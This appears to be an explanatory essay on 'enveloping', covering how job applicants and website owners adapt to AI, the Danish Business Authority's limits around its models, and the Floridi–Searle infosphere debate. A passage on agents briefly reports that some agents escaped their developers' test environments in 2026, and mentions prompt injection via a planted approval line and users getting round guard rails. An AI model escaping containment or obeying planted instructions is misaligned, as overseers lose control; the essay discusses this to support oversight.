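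People may present themselves as more analytical to an AI because they expect it to value analytical qualities. In the college experiment, participants thought an AI would put much more weight on these qualities than a person would (5.79 against 4.19). Goergen and colleagues tested this explanation by asking some participants to write down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong. These participants then described themselves much as they would to a human. When the researchers suggested that an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, participants presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people facing a human assessor did.

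In other cases of enveloping, the makers of a dishwasher know what a spray arm can do, and a company can look up a published word list. These participants were adapting to their own assumptions about the AI, and the AI might not have rated analytical people any higher. An employer that uses AI could therefore change how applicants behave without intending to, and improving the AI would not prevent this unless people's beliefs about AI also changed.

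Goergen and colleagues focused on analytical and intuitive traits, but in one study they also asked about other traits. People facing an AI gave themselves lower ratings for creativity, risk-taking, effort, and attention to ethical and social considerations. These results were exploratory, but if they hold up, they are more worrying than the main finding, because an applicant for a nursing job might play down qualities that patients need.

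### Whether different people get the job

In an invented example, an employer wants people who rate themselves at least 6 out of 7 for analytical thinking. Three applicants would rate themselves 5.4, 5.7 and 5.9 if a human were assessing them, so none would get through. If each adds 0.4 because the assessor is an AI, the second and third get through.

Goergen and colleagues made this calculation with real answers from people who had taken part twice. With a cut-off of 6, 27% of participants would be selected only if an AI assessed them. Other cut-offs gave similar patterns.

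The 27% depends on a cut-off that the researchers chose, and no employer hired or rejected anybody. People also answer the same questions a little differently from one week to the next, so some would have crossed the cut-off anyway. Many employers fill a fixed number of jobs rather than hiring everyone who meets a fixed standard. If every applicant exaggerates equally, an employer with one job still picks the same applicant. The stronger effect among younger people suggests that some people exaggerate more than others, and those who have read advice on beating the software may exaggerate most. An employer could then end up selecting people for their beliefs about how the AI judges applicants.

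Keeping a human in the process helps a little. In another study, some participants learned that an AI would assess the early stages and a person would make the final decision. Their median total in the ranking task was 19, compared with 18 for the AI alone and 20 for a human alone.

### Pages written so that AI search will cite them

Website owners have a similar problem, since AI search engines answer a question directly and cite only a few pages. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) cites an analysis of 68,879 Google searches in which 1% of users who got an AI summary clicked on a source in it. When there was no summary, 15% clicked on an ordinary result. Having fewer clicks makes it more important for a site to be among the cited sources.

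An industry called generative engine optimisation has grown up to help. Adding an llms.txt file leaves the text that visitors read unchanged, but much of the industry's advice is about changing that text. In *Generative Engine Optimization*, Chen and Chen (2025) advise companies to write for "machine scannability" and to get other publications to write about them. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) tests rewriting tactics that include adopting a more authoritative tone and replacing discussion with statistics wherever possible. These tactics make a cautious writer sound more certain, even though the writer has learned nothing new.

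Much of it may not work. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected 158,099 answers to commercial questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days, with 468,037 citations. In the larger of their two markets, home internet in the United States, they first compared pages across different websites, and then compared pages only with others on the same site. The figures are the difference in citations that went with each feature:

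| Feature of the page | Across websites | Within a website |
|---|---|---|
| Block of frequently asked questions | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Structured data | +7.5% | −5.3% |
| Faster loading (by one standard deviation) | +11.7% | −1.1% |

None of the differences within a website was statistically significant. Popular sites get more citations for other reasons and also use these features more, so a comparison across sites overstates the features' effect.

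Pages that matched the questions people ask did have more citations. A page whose best-matching paragraph was one standard deviation closer to one of the questions had 15.5% more citations than others on its site. A person with the same question would probably prefer that page too. But the features of a page explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations within a website, while the results of ChatGPT's own searches explained 32%. ChatGPT rewrites each question into new searches every time, and website owners can't see them.

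Chen and Koudas used small, cheap versions of the models and found associations rather than proof of cause, but their results give good reason to doubt simpler comparisons. IR Impact's *How can IROs increase annual report visibility in generative AI?* (2026), written for investor-relations staff, describes a study that favours annual reports published as web pages. According to *Study*, a summary from USTP, the Austrian university involved, companies with web reports appear three times as often in ChatGPT's answers as those that rely on PDFs. USTP worked with nexxar, a consultancy that produces online reports. Large, well-known companies may be more likely to pay for a web version, and ChatGPT may mention them more anyway. But a web page is easier to read on a phone, so a company that takes the advice has little to lose.

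Some site owners add question blocks for an AI that ignores them, and some job applicants emphasize how logical they are for an AI that may not reward it. Both are acting on a guess about the AI, and human readers have to scroll past the text they add.

### Haven't people always written for their assessors?

On one view, writing for software is just another case of adapting to an audience, and nothing important has changed. Applicants to a bank have always dressed and written differently from applicants to a theatre company, and company chairmen called losses "challenges" long before computers could count the words in their reports.

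Goergen and colleagues have evidence on this, because one of their studies included people who described themselves with no assessor. Their average analytical score was 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. The reply is therefore right that people adjust for humans too, but the adjustment for an AI was more than twice as large.

That comparison covers only one trait, the one people associate with AI. Applicants may exaggerate their warmth or enthusiasm more for a human interviewer than for an AI. The figures show that AI changes how people misrepresent themselves, but they don't show whether people do so more overall.

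The study of company reports is more direct evidence against the reply. Companies that only wanted to sound cheerful to people would have had no reason to single out the words on a list published for researchers and software. Singling out those words was new in 2011, though companies did it on a small scale.

Human recruiters have different tastes, so a candidate who seems too dreamy to one may appeal to another. If thousands of employers buy the same software, or if applicants everywhere share the same idea of what AI scores highly, applicants will all adjust in the same direction. Employers would then learn less from each application, and people whose strength is intuition would have fewer places to show it.

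### Clean tables and altered selves

Tagging a table takes a company a little staff time and doesn't change the figures. The same is true of publishing a web version of a report, or a page that answers the question in its title. These changes often help human readers, and the company can reverse them. The only likely losers are those who can't afford the work, such as a small firm competing with one that has a reporting department.

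Replacing "terminated" with "ended" is harder to judge. A single change like this is trivial, and every reader knows what it means. But if companies routinely avoid plain words for bad news, investors will find bad news harder to spot, whether or not they use software. Drafting a filing so that an AI misses something is much more deceptive, because it works only if the reader is misled.

Applicants who hide their intuition or their concern for others may lose a job that their real qualities would have won, or get one that doesn't suit them. They also have less choice than a company does. Nobody forces them to exaggerate, but each has reason to if the others do, and an individual can't apply a hundred times with small variations to find out what the software rewards.

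Employers could do more about this than applicants can. In *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates’ Behavior* (2025), an article for managers, Goergen and colleagues recommend that companies be open about what their AI evaluates and check regularly whether candidates have started to present themselves in similar ways. Openness would correct false beliefs about AI, but it would also help applicants tailor their applications more accurately. An employer that announces that its software assesses empathy should expect many applicants to present themselves as empathetic. It would do better to ask for something hard to fake, such as a work sample.

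## The Danish Business Authority: envelopes as a safeguard

Job applicants change how they describe themselves to suit software whose workings they can't examine. The philosopher Scott Robbins wants people to restrict the software instead. He argues that if nobody can explain how a system reaches its decisions, it should operate only inside an envelope, a small physical or virtual environment where its mistakes can't do much harm. A Danish government agency had already begun to work in much this way.

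### Robbins's five kinds of knowledge

Much of today's AI learns patterns from data, and even its developers often can't say why it gave a particular answer. One response is to demand explanations. Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, agrees that people deserve an explanation when a bank refuses them a loan. But he thinks the demand is misplaced for software that classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or harmless, which may work well because it doesn't rely on reasons a person could put into words. He would rather ask which decisions people should leave to a system that can't provide explanations.

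To answer that, he says, people need to know five things about the system. The mole classifier illustrates them:

- **Training data** is what the system learned from. Developers trained classifiers of this kind mostly on pictures of fair skin, so they do worse on darker skin. A clinic that knows this can test the software on darker-skinned patients first, or not use it for them.
- **Inputs** are what the system receives in use. The classifier accepts a picture of a mole and nothing else.
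- **Function** is what people use it for. Because the classifier has one stated job, a hospital can measure how often it gets that job right.
- **Outputs** are all the things it can do. The classifier can only answer "malignant" or "not malignant".
- **Boundaries** are the situations it is meant for. For the classifier, these might be skin examinations in a clinic, where a doctor takes the picture.

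A strict limit on one of these can make up for a loose limit on another. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, could receive live video from security cameras all over the world and still only suggest moves. A robot that swings hammers and blades might be acceptable in a protected arena, even if nobody knows anything else about it. A driverless car has neither protection, since it can encounter almost anything on a road and its outputs can kill.

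Robbins also considers software that listens to emergency calls and tells the operator whether a caller's voice pattern suggests a cardiac arrest. There are four possible outcomes. A correct alarm may save a life, and a false one may send an ambulance unnecessarily. If the software correctly stays silent, nothing changes, and if it misses a cardiac arrest, Robbins says, the patient is no worse off than without it. This last claim is too optimistic, because an operator who has come to rely on the software may stop listening for the signs. A patient could then die whom the operator would otherwise have helped. To judge whether an output is harmless, we also need to know how people will respond to it.

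Robbins's strictest claim is that people should not use a machine if its envelope is too difficult to build. In 2019 he included driverless cars among these machines. A complete envelope for them would keep pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers off the road, and he wanted society to have the chance to decide that it was not worth it.

Waymo's record counts against Robbins's verdict on self-driving cars. Its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, on streets full of pedestrians, even though nobody could list everything the cars encounter there. An operational design domain limits where a car drives but not what happens in front of it. Good evidence about results can therefore sometimes replace a closed list of inputs. But Waymo could collect that evidence only by driving among people who had not agreed to take part, and Robbins's rule would help most before such evidence exists.

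### Eight models at the business register

The Danish Business Authority has about 700 staff and keeps the country's register of some 809,000 companies. It also enforces company and accounting law and receives around 292,000 annual statements a year. In 2017 it set up a Machine Learning Lab, partly because the number of documents was growing fast. As a public authority, it must be able to justify its decisions to the businesses they affect.

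*Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021) examines eight of the lab's projects. Six helped staff check what companies had submitted. These models looked for signs of fraud among new companies, violations in two kinds of accounting text, wrong industry codes and missing signatures. They also read the details on photographed identity documents. A seventh model predicted bankruptcies for outside advisers who help struggling companies, and the eighth was meant to recommend content to visitors to the authority's website.

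Between August 2018 and October 2020, the researchers held 21 interviews with 14 people, including everyone who worked in the lab. One researcher worked at the authority roughly every other day and kept a diary. The team also checked the authority's stored code to confirm which model each project used, and asked the data scientists to describe each project's inputs, model and outputs on a standard form.

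The researchers had not expected to find enveloping. They noticed the resemblance to Robbins's list while analysing the interviews, and the staff had devised their limits without drawing on his work. This makes it less likely that the researchers found enveloping only because they were looking for it. However, the authority paid for half of one researcher's doctorate, and the team interviewed none of the companies whose documents the models checked.

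### A signature and a toy animal

The authority's signature checker is the clearest example of an unexplainable model that the staff accepted because of the limits around it. Anyone who founds a company in Denmark has to submit a signed document. The check works like this:

1. The founder submits an image of the document.
2. A filter checks that the image really is of a document.
3. A neural network estimates three probabilities: that the document has a handwritten signature, that it has a digital one, and that it has none.
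4. If the network finds no signature, or is unsure, a case worker looks at the document.
5. The case worker decides whether to reject it.

The lab added the filter after an outside tester gave the network a picture of a wooden toy animal, which it classified as a signed document. The network had been trained only on scans and photographs of black-and-white documents, so its answers to anything else were unpredictable. The lab left the network as it was and stopped such pictures from reaching it.

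Nobody could explain the network's individual answers, but the authority didn't need such explanations to justify rejecting a document. A founder who phones to ask why will hear that a case worker looked at the document and found no signature. One data scientist said the case worker doesn't have to blame "a variable 644 in the corner" for the rejection.

The lab decided differently for fraud. A case worker can't tell at a glance whether a new company is a front, and needs to know why the model flagged it. *Challenges of Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box AI Systems* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2020), a companion article for managers, reports that the lab turned down a deep neural network because it would have been too complex to explain. The lab chose gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. This model is less opaque, though not transparent, and can give some idea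 of which factors mattered most. The companion article calls it explainable, while the 2021 study says that boosting makes a decision tree far more difficult to explain.

The signature check lets an unsigned document move on to the next stage if the network classifies it as signed with high confidence. The toy animal was a mistake of this kind. Asatiani and colleagues write that a case worker always verifies what a customer-facing model suggests, but the companion article describes manual checks only for documents that the network has flagged as incomplete or classified with low confidence. These checks therefore protect founders from wrongful rejection better than they keep faulty documents out of the register.

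### Limits on data, inputs, outputs and tasks

The authority gave each model a small, well-defined task and connected the models only loosely, so that a fault in one would be less likely to spread. A team leader compared this to feeding a dragon "one little biscuit at a time". This design also made errors easier to trace, because staff could examine one simple step instead of a whole process.

The lab asked specialists to label documents by hand for use as training data. For one project it had around 6,000 labelled documents, and it kept some back for testing after asking specialists whether the mix was realistic. Its models changed only when staff retrained them. The lab refused to use models that keep learning from new cases by themselves, because these could pick up a bias that nobody noticed.

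This caution can leave a model out of date, because people who commit fraud change their methods. One case worker recalled a year in which many fraudulent companies were bakeries. The same people had since moved on to selling flowers or making computers, so a model that still flagged bakeries would have missed them. A model that learned continuously might have adapted sooner, but staff would have found its behaviour harder to test and explain.

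The limits on inputs were partly about image quality. People photographed their identity documents in poor light, at odd angles and against varied backgrounds, and the lab's ready-made software read them badly. The lab improved the results by rotating each image before the software read it.

The models mostly produced probabilities or warnings, and none made a final decision affecting a person or company. The authority also has about 160 fixed rules for checking annual reports. The checks range from technical format to whether assets match liabilities. Some rules stop a company from filing until it corrects an error, while others only warn of a possible mistake and let it continue.

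The researchers found no discussion of function, the remaining item on Robbins's list, which they take to mean ruling out things a model could do but shouldn't. They think this is because the law already defined each project's purpose. But the lab's chief data scientist told them that one model used data connected to individuals' incomes, which are secret in Denmark, and needed extra controls to keep it within "our initial intentions". Even when the law defines a model's purpose at the start of a project, someone still has to notice if the model begins to be used for other purposes.

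### Staff as part of the envelope

Asatiani and colleagues call the authority's approach "sociotechnical envelopment", because it used people and procedures as well as software to limit the models. Case workers proposed most of the projects, helped to prepare the data and judged whether the results were useful. A steering committee decided which prototypes the authority would use, and outside contractors then installed and maintained them. The authority reviewed each model at set intervals and budgeted for the reviews from the start.

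Case workers could also change the threshold at which some models raised a warning. Suppose, hypothetically, that the fraud model scores each new company from 0 to 1 and flags those above 0.7. A team with time to spare could lower the threshold to 0.5 and investigate more companies, while an overstretched team could raise it to 0.9. Case workers could also "mute" a model that was no use at all. They did this once, and the lab withdrew the model and retrained it. The team leader said that these powers had done a lot to make staff accept the technology.

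Working on the models also helped the case workers understand them. One non-technical case worker said that training a model and examining its output had made the model much clearer. Explanations alone worked less well, and an outside adviser compared listening to a data scientist to hearing a teacher explain brain surgery to five-year-olds.

The case worker who makes the final decision is the most important part of this envelope, and possibly the weakest. The authority can forcibly dissolve a company and may then have to defend the decision in court. The team leader explained that the law requires the authority to document only the case worker's decision, because a human is always involved, but that the authority also wanted to be able to explain the model's advice. Other organisations may do only what the law requires. A case worker who approves whatever the model recommends would satisfy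 the law but give the company very little protection.

This safeguard works better for some tasks than others. Anyone can check a signature in seconds, but a suspicion of fraud takes time to investigate, and a busy case worker may simply accept the score. The researchers did not measure how often staff overruled the models, how many wrong decisions reached companies, or whether that number had fallen. Their study shows that an ordinary public body can set and maintain such limits, but not how much harm the limits prevented.

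In the companion article, Asatiani and colleagues suggest three conditions for using a model that nobody can explain. Its opacity must add as little risk to people as possible, the law must not require an explanation of how it works, and staff must be able to contain its effects and control its output. The signature checker easily meets these conditions, but a model that decided by itself whether to close a company would not.

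Asatiani and colleagues advise organisations to look hard for an understandable model before relying on an envelope. When data are limited, many different models often predict about equally well, and there is a good chance that at least one is understandable. In most of the authority's projects, choosing a more transparent model made almost no difference to performance.

### The same fence for success and for safety

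Floridi describes the conditions in which a machine will succeed, while Robbins describes those in which people should accept it. A single limit can meet both sets of conditions. The filter in front of the signature checker makes the network more accurate, because it receives only the kind of picture it can handle, and safer, because the authority no longer acts on meaningless answers. The fence around a factory robot likewise helps the robot work and makes it safer.

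Some of the authority's other measures served mainly one purpose. Rotating the identity documents to help the software read them was enveloping in Floridi's sense, as was asking companies to file their annual reports in a structured format for machines as well as in a PDF for people. The authority banned models that learn by themselves mainly as a protection, and accepted that its models would adapt more slowly as a result.

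A network that improved enough to recognise a toy animal would no longer need the filter to do its job, which is the generality objection again. But people would still have reason to limit a machine they could not explain, and perhaps more reason, because they would probably give a more capable machine more important work. The objection therefore weakens Robbins's argument for envelopes much less than it weakens Floridi's.

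A protective envelope can also harm the people it is meant to protect. On Robbins's imaginary road, pedestrians would be safe from driverless cars because they could no longer use the road. He also imagines machines that rely on sensors implanted in people, and so can't detect anyone who refuses one. At the Danish authority, the models and the staff did most of the adjusting, and founders still only had to sign and submit a document. So it matters who an envelope restricts, as well as what it prevents.

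### Models and agents with no fixed job

Robbins's list suits a system with one job, like the mole classifier, but it is much harder to apply to an AI agent that reads its user's email, browses the web and buys things. Such an agent accepts almost any text as input, and its function is whatever the user asks for. Its outputs include everything its tools can do, and its boundaries extend to every account and website it can reach.

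Robbins accepted that his requirements would rule out general AI, which he described as having many tasks, varied outputs and unlimited inputs. This did not worry him because he thought general AI was "not even on the horizon", and he compared discussing its ethics to debating whether to eat unicorns. Today's agents already fit much of his description. In 2026 some of them got out of their developers' test environments, which prompted scrutiny from European regulators.

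Taken strictly, his argument means that people should not use such agents at all. A milder version would limit each *use* of a general model rather than the model itself. For example, the Danish authority could use a general model to check signatures, discarding any answer except "signed", "unsigned" or "unsure". The model would then have a fixed function and harmless outputs, whatever else it could do. This works, but only by giving up the flexibility that makes a general model attractive.

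The inputs are harder to limit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, so it may treat a sentence in a document as a command. A filter like the Danish one would stop a toy animal, but not a genuine document with a line telling the model to approve it. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, but *From Performance to Purpose* (2026) notes that these guard rails don't always work and that users can get round them.

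For this reason, some software researchers now put the limits outside the model. *Grounded Inference* (2026) recommends using generative AI only for steps that ordinary code can't perform, and enclosing those steps in fixed rules. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) goes further and proposes a "Deterministic Envelope", in which a language model may work in any order and produce different drafts each time. Before a result can take effect, it must pass a check whose conditions the model can't change.

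A company might write to the business register about a change of address. A language model could read the letter, look up the company and draft the new entry without following a fixed procedure. Before saving anything, ordinary code would check that the company exists, that the postcode is real and that only the address has changed. If the draft also replaced a director, the code would reject it. But if the model copied the house number incorrectly, the entry would probably pass, because a wrong address can still be valid.

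The exit has to come before the model does anything that people can't undo. This is simple for an entry in a register. It isn't simple for an agent that sends messages or spends money as it works, because each of those actions needs its own check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly recommends enforcing an agent's permissions each time it tries to use a tool.

Organisations can also choose which systems their staff use. Toorajipour, Perozzo and colleagues drew on 46 interviews with senior professionals at a multinational consultancy to study the choice between powerful outside chatbots and secure internal ones. Keeping a chatbot internal can limit where confidential information goes, but it doesn't make the answers more reliable.

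In *How To Realize Efficiency From AI Without Compromising Control and Safety*, Penttinen, who took part in the Danish study, recommends sociotechnical envelopment to organisations, especially those in the public sector. Penttinen advises them to arrange the people, processes and data around a model instead of trying to make every model explainable. Many public bodies lack the practical rules they would need to do this for language models. *Bridging NASSS Domains and Resilience Pillars to Mitigate LLM Risk* argues that governance standards set out broad duties but don't specify when a case should go to someone more senior or more expert. The Danish thresholds and mute button are simple examples of such rules.

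A person can't always make the final check on an agent's work the way the case worker does for signatures. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that someone who approves an agent's overall plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a single step. It recommends measuring whether supervisors detect errors and recover from them, not just whether the software has an approval button. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), people also struggle to supervise agents that act faster and on a larger scale than humans can, and emergency stops may come too late for irreversible actions.

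Closer supervision would help, but *Regulating AI Agents* adds that it can take away much of the benefit of having an agent work by itself. The Danish authority could have people check its models' results because the checks were quick and the models had already reduced the number of cases. If checking an agent's work takes as long as doing it, a safe envelope may leave little reason to use the agent.

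## What the idea of the infosphere adds

The staff of the Danish Business Authority set limits around their signature checker without a theory of what the world is made of. Floridi, however, places enveloping within a much larger account, in which people are turning their world into an infosphere. Part of that account helps explain why many small changes can matter together, but its most ambitious part has drawn heavy criticism.

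### The word before Floridi

The economist Kenneth Boulding was using the word "infosphere" by 1970. *An Illustrated Introduction to the Infosphere* (Van der Veer Martens, 2015) explains that Boulding counted it as one of six spheres, alongside society, living things, water, rock and air. It consisted of conversation, books, television, church services, lectures and whatever people learn by observing the physical world. Boulding treated it as a segment of society, but one with a good claim to dominate the others, because he thought all development was essentially learning.

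A year later the word appeared in a less flattering sense. In *Books*, a *Time* review of a satirical novel about two vanished rock stars, Sheppard (1971) called the infosphere a "layer of electronic and typographical smog" made of clichés from journalism, entertainment, advertising and government. Sheppard thought people understood it about as well as fish understand water.

Floridi came up with the term independently in the 1990s. His 1999 definition covers all services and documents in any medium, from mathematical formulae to films, much like a description of an enormous library. For Boulding and Sheppard, the infosphere was something people produced and took in. Floridi's later definitions add machines that process information alongside people, which connects the idea to enveloping.

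### A narrow sense and a broad one

Even in the narrow sense introduced at the start, the infosphere is the whole environment of information, including the people and machines that process it. It includes a bus timetable, the passenger who reads the timetable, and the app that displays it.

In the broad sense, "infosphere" is another name for reality, so it includes even a stone at the bottom of the sea. Floridi introduces this sense in *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), suggesting that if we interpret reality in terms of information, "what is real is informational and what is informational is real" (quoted in Lanzieri 2025, *Henri Bergson and philosophy as conceptual design*).

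Van der Veer Martens explains that, in Floridi's most basic sense, a piece of data is a difference, or a lack of uniformity. A black dot on a white page is one example, and the edge where a stone stops and the water begins is another. Such differences don't involve messages, and they exist whether or not anyone notices them. Floridi describes objects as clusters of these differences, and calls the resulting view informational structural realism.

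### Onlife, inforgs and re-ontologising

Floridi uses "onlife" for a life in which being online and offline have merged. Someone who walks to a bakery with a phone may be adding to a map app's estimate of how busy the bakery is, and the next customer may use that estimate to decide when to come. It would be hard to say which part of the outing took place online. Floridi's own example is an app that tracks its user's location.

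An "inforg" is an informational organism. In a 2007 lecture, Floridi predicted that people would become connected inforgs rather than cyborgs, so nobody would need an implant. For example, when a commuter taps a travel card on a gate, gets an alert about a cancelled train and takes a bus instead, the gate, the alert system and the commuter are all processing information about the same journey. According to Van der Veer Martens, the category runs from a sunflower responding to light to a network of supercomputers, and it seems wide enough to include companies and nations. Floridi gives people a special place in it because they are conscious of themselves and can determine their own actions.

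To re-ontologise something is to change what it is. A library that owns a printed novel can lend it until it falls apart. If it has a one-year licence for the electronic version, it has to renew the licence or lose the book. Readers get the same text either way, but the library has temporary access instead of an object. Floridi foresaw something like this in 1995, when he wrote that libraries would move from lending physical copies to providing access and charging for time.

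He also warned that such changes would create a new kind of digital divide, between people who can influence the results and people who can only be affected by them. This warning applies directly to enveloping. For example, a reader with a good internet connection may still have no say in whether the library buys books or licences.

### Searle's objection

John Searle, a philosopher of mind at Berkeley, attacked *The Fourth Revolution* in a review in October 2014. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarises the distinction his attack is based on. Searle calls some things, such as mountains and molecules, observer-independent, because they exist whatever anyone thinks about them. Others, such as money and marriage, are observer-relative, because they exist only through people's attitudes. A banknote would be just a piece of paper if nobody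 treated it as money.

Floridi wrote to the magazine to object, and Searle restated his argument in the reply that The New York Review of Books printed below the letter. It has four steps:

1. Some information exists in conscious thought. A person who knows that it is raining has this information whatever anyone else believes.
2. Other information exists in books, computers and temperature gauges, but only because conscious people can interpret them.
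3. Both kinds therefore depend on consciousness.
4. Consciousness depends on the brain, which depends on physics and chemistry. Information therefore comes too late in this order to be what reality is fundamentally made of.

The liquid in a thermometer rises on a hot day even in an empty house. On Searle's view, the rise is a physical event, and it becomes information about the temperature only because people use thermometers to measure it.

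Searle also rejected the "fourth revolution" of the title. Floridi argues that Copernicus, Darwin and Freud each removed humanity from the centre of things, and that the computing pioneer Alan Turing did so again, because people now share the world of information with machines. Searle replied that he found nothing in Turing's work remotely like Floridi's views about inforgs and the infosphere. Searle seems right about Turing, but other people can draw a lesson from Turing's work that Turing himself never drew.

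### Floridi's reply, and what each side establishes

In *Luciano Floridi responds to NYROB review of The Fourth Revolution*, Floridi called the review "astonishingly shallow and misguided". He claims that people now *understand* the world in terms of information, for example when they describe DNA as a code or the mind as software running on the brain. He denied claiming that the world in itself is informational and said that, like Kant, he doesn't know what the world is like in itself.

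He also argued that Searle's two categories leave out things that depend on a relation. Whether something is food depends on both the substance and the animal that eats it, but it isn't a matter of opinion, because sand is never food. Similarly, a train timetable is information only if there is the right kind of message and receiver.

Searle was not satisfied, and again quoted the sentence about the real and the informational, asking whether Floridi now wanted to deny it. He added that any way of conceptualising the world gives us information about it, so calling our conceptualisations informational is trivial. He concluded that Floridi's claim was "either false or trivial".

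Searle is right that the sentence in the book seems to claim more than the letter defends. Floridi called it a suggestion and made it depend on interpreting reality in a certain way, but a reader could easily miss this. Searle's argument doesn't refute the position in the letter, because there Floridi is not claiming that reality consists of information. But then the broad sense of "infosphere" is only a way to describe reality, not a discovery about what it is.

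The charge of triviality is weaker. A map gives information about a mountain without describing the mountain *as* information. Similarly, an eighteenth-century astronomer who compared the heavens to clockwork gave people information about the planets without describing them as a code. Floridi claims that people have recently begun to think of genes, minds and economies as information. This could be exaggerated, so it isn't true by definition.

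The comparison with food leaves the central disagreement open. Searle could accept that a timetable needs a receiver but insist that the receiver be conscious. Floridi can hardly agree, because he counts sunflowers as inforgs. He could instead argue that information consists of differences, such as the edge of a stone, which need no observer. Searle could then ask why anyone should call a difference "information". If the word means only that, calling reality informational comes close to saying that reality is not all the same, which few people would deny.

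The theory of enveloping doesn't depend on the answer. When a warehouse robot reads a marker on the floor and turns left, the marker is, on Searle's view, information only to the people who designed the system, and the robot merely reacts to a pattern of light. The robot reaches the right shelf whether or not Searle is correct. Floridi wouldn't say that it understands the marker, since he describes such machines as no cleverer than a toaster. Even if information is observer-relative, it can have large effects, just as money leads people to build roads and close factories.

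Other philosophers joined the dispute. McGinn (2014) wrote to the magazine in support of Searle, and Pietarinen, in *What your computer still can't know*, defended the objection against Selmer Bringsjord's attempted refutation. Ned O'Gorman made a more practical point in The Hedgehog Review. He found Searle persuasive about consciousness but not reassuring, because people already behave as though computers had beliefs and desires. Floridi made a similar point in his letter, writing that the pressing problem is what our environments are gradually enabling digital systems to achieve.

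### Does everything in the infosphere have moral value?

Floridi has also based an ethics on the idea of the infosphere, as Van der Veer Martens describes. He argues that if everything that exists is an informational object, then everything, including paintings, stars and stones, has at least a minimal claim to moral respect. He calls the impoverishment of the infosphere "entropy" and regards it as an evil. In his view, people should avoid causing entropy, prevent it and remove it, and increase the quantity, quality and variety of information.

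The philosopher Philip Brey objects that Floridi has not made an acceptable case for this. We can easily explain why someone shouldn't smash a neighbour's vase, since the neighbour values it, but it is much harder to explain how smashing a vase that nobody wants could wrong the vase itself.

Floridi answers that ethics has widened its concern before, from people to animals and then to the rest of living nature, and that including everything completes the process. He can add that the respect owed to a vase may be very small, so a person's needs would easily outweigh it. This makes the position less alarming, but it doesn't explain why a vase is owed any respect. People came to care about animals largely because animals can suffer, and merely existing doesn't obviously give us a reason of the same kind.

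Brey's objection matters for enveloping because the infosphere can grow without benefiting people. A warehouse that recorded every movement of its pickers' arms would add a great deal of information to the world. Whether the pickers benefited would depend on what managers did with the records. Floridi could reply that the quality of information counts as well as the quantity, but accurate, well-organised records could still help a manager set a harmful target. Floridi's worry that enveloping may force people to adjust makes sense even to someone who thinks stones have no moral claims.

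### Grunwald's test

Armin Grunwald, a philosopher who works on the consequences of technology, criticises Floridi for a different reason. He objects to a political essay reprinted with responses by Floridi and Noller (2022), in *The Green and the Blue*. Floridi argues there that a mature information society needs a new political philosophy, one that starts from the relations between people instead of treating society as a set of separate individuals assembled like Lego bricks.

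Grunwald, in *The information society*, finds that in most passages of Floridi's essay a reader could delete the word "information" from "information society", or replace it with "modern", and lose nothing. The essay ends with 69 articles for the future society, and only five of them contain terms related to information. Floridi calls for tolerance, justice, peace and freedom, but Europe needed these at least as badly in the 1920s and 1930s.

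Grunwald doesn't doubt that digital technology is changing society profoundly, but he objects that Floridi never shows how the change supports his philosophical conclusion. Although the objection concerns a different essay, it suggests a good test for the infosphere, which is whether a claim loses anything when the word is removed.

Grunwald does agree with Floridi that software guides and regulates what people do far more strongly than older technologies did. A hammer makes some actions easier than others, but its owner can still use it to prop open a door. An online form can prevent applicants from continuing until they enter a postcode in the approved format. A search engine's ranking affects what people find, and then what they do. Grunwald notes that such rules often lack transparency or democratic approval. So living among digital systems is distinctive, even if it doesn't require a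 new philosophy of politics.

### Blasimme on ends, means and resistance

In a Syndicate symposium, the bioethicist Alessandro Blasimme asked Floridi whether people are the purpose of enveloping or merely the means by which it happens. Floridi's 2023 book *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* also raises this question, which comes from Kant, who held that we must never treat a person merely as a means.

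Blasimme describes enveloping very broadly. It includes giving AI systems the data they need, reorganising institutions such as hospitals so that AI can deliver their services, and reforming ethical norms and regulation so that people will trust decisions made by AI and regard them as legitimate. This last kind of change calls for caution. A patient gains something by learning to accept an automated diagnosis because it has proved reliable, but if a hospital persuades the patient to accept it mainly so that the system can go into service, the hospital is adapting the patient's trust to suit the system.

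Kant's principle, though, forbids treating people *only* as means, without regard for their own purposes. Hiring a plumber uses him as a means, but that isn't wrong in itself. The warehouse worker who keeps the floor clear for robots is also a means to their success, but he is paid and can leave. Whether he is treated only as a means depends on the details of the case, such as whether he can refuse an unsafe task.

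Blasimme also asks whether anyone can resist the digital transformation. Floridi holds that it has happened, that nobody can undo it and that it won't happen again. This gives Blasimme the impression that people can question the process but can't stop it or even interfere with it much. He thinks this explains why the book keeps moving between deep philosophical questions and piecemeal remedies.

In his reply, Floridi accepts a tension between human freedom and the momentum of technology. He finds the Kantian question helpful but would add approaches that look at how responsibility is spread across people and machines. He hopes people will shape their future through better design. He is blunter in his reply to Durante, where he treats the process as certain and only how to manage it as an open question.

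This answer doesn't distinguish the whole process from its parts. Computers will not disappear, but a particular envelope need not be permanent. American cities have repealed jaywalking laws, and website owners turn crawlers away. The idea that digitalisation is irreversible doesn't help a council decide whether to build a fenced lane for driverless vehicles, because the council can still vote against the fence.

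### Enveloping and enframing

In his reply to Blasimme, Floridi also compares enveloping with what the German philosopher Martin Heidegger called enframing (*Gestell*). This is the outlook that comes with modern technology, in which everything appears as a stock of raw material ready for use. A forester with this outlook sees a wood as so many cubic metres of timber.

The forester has not yet changed the wood. If he fells it and replants it in straight rows so that a harvesting machine can drive between them, he has enveloped it. In Syndicate, Floridi says that enframing concerns how people conceive of the world, while enveloping concerns how they design it so that digital technologies will succeed in it.

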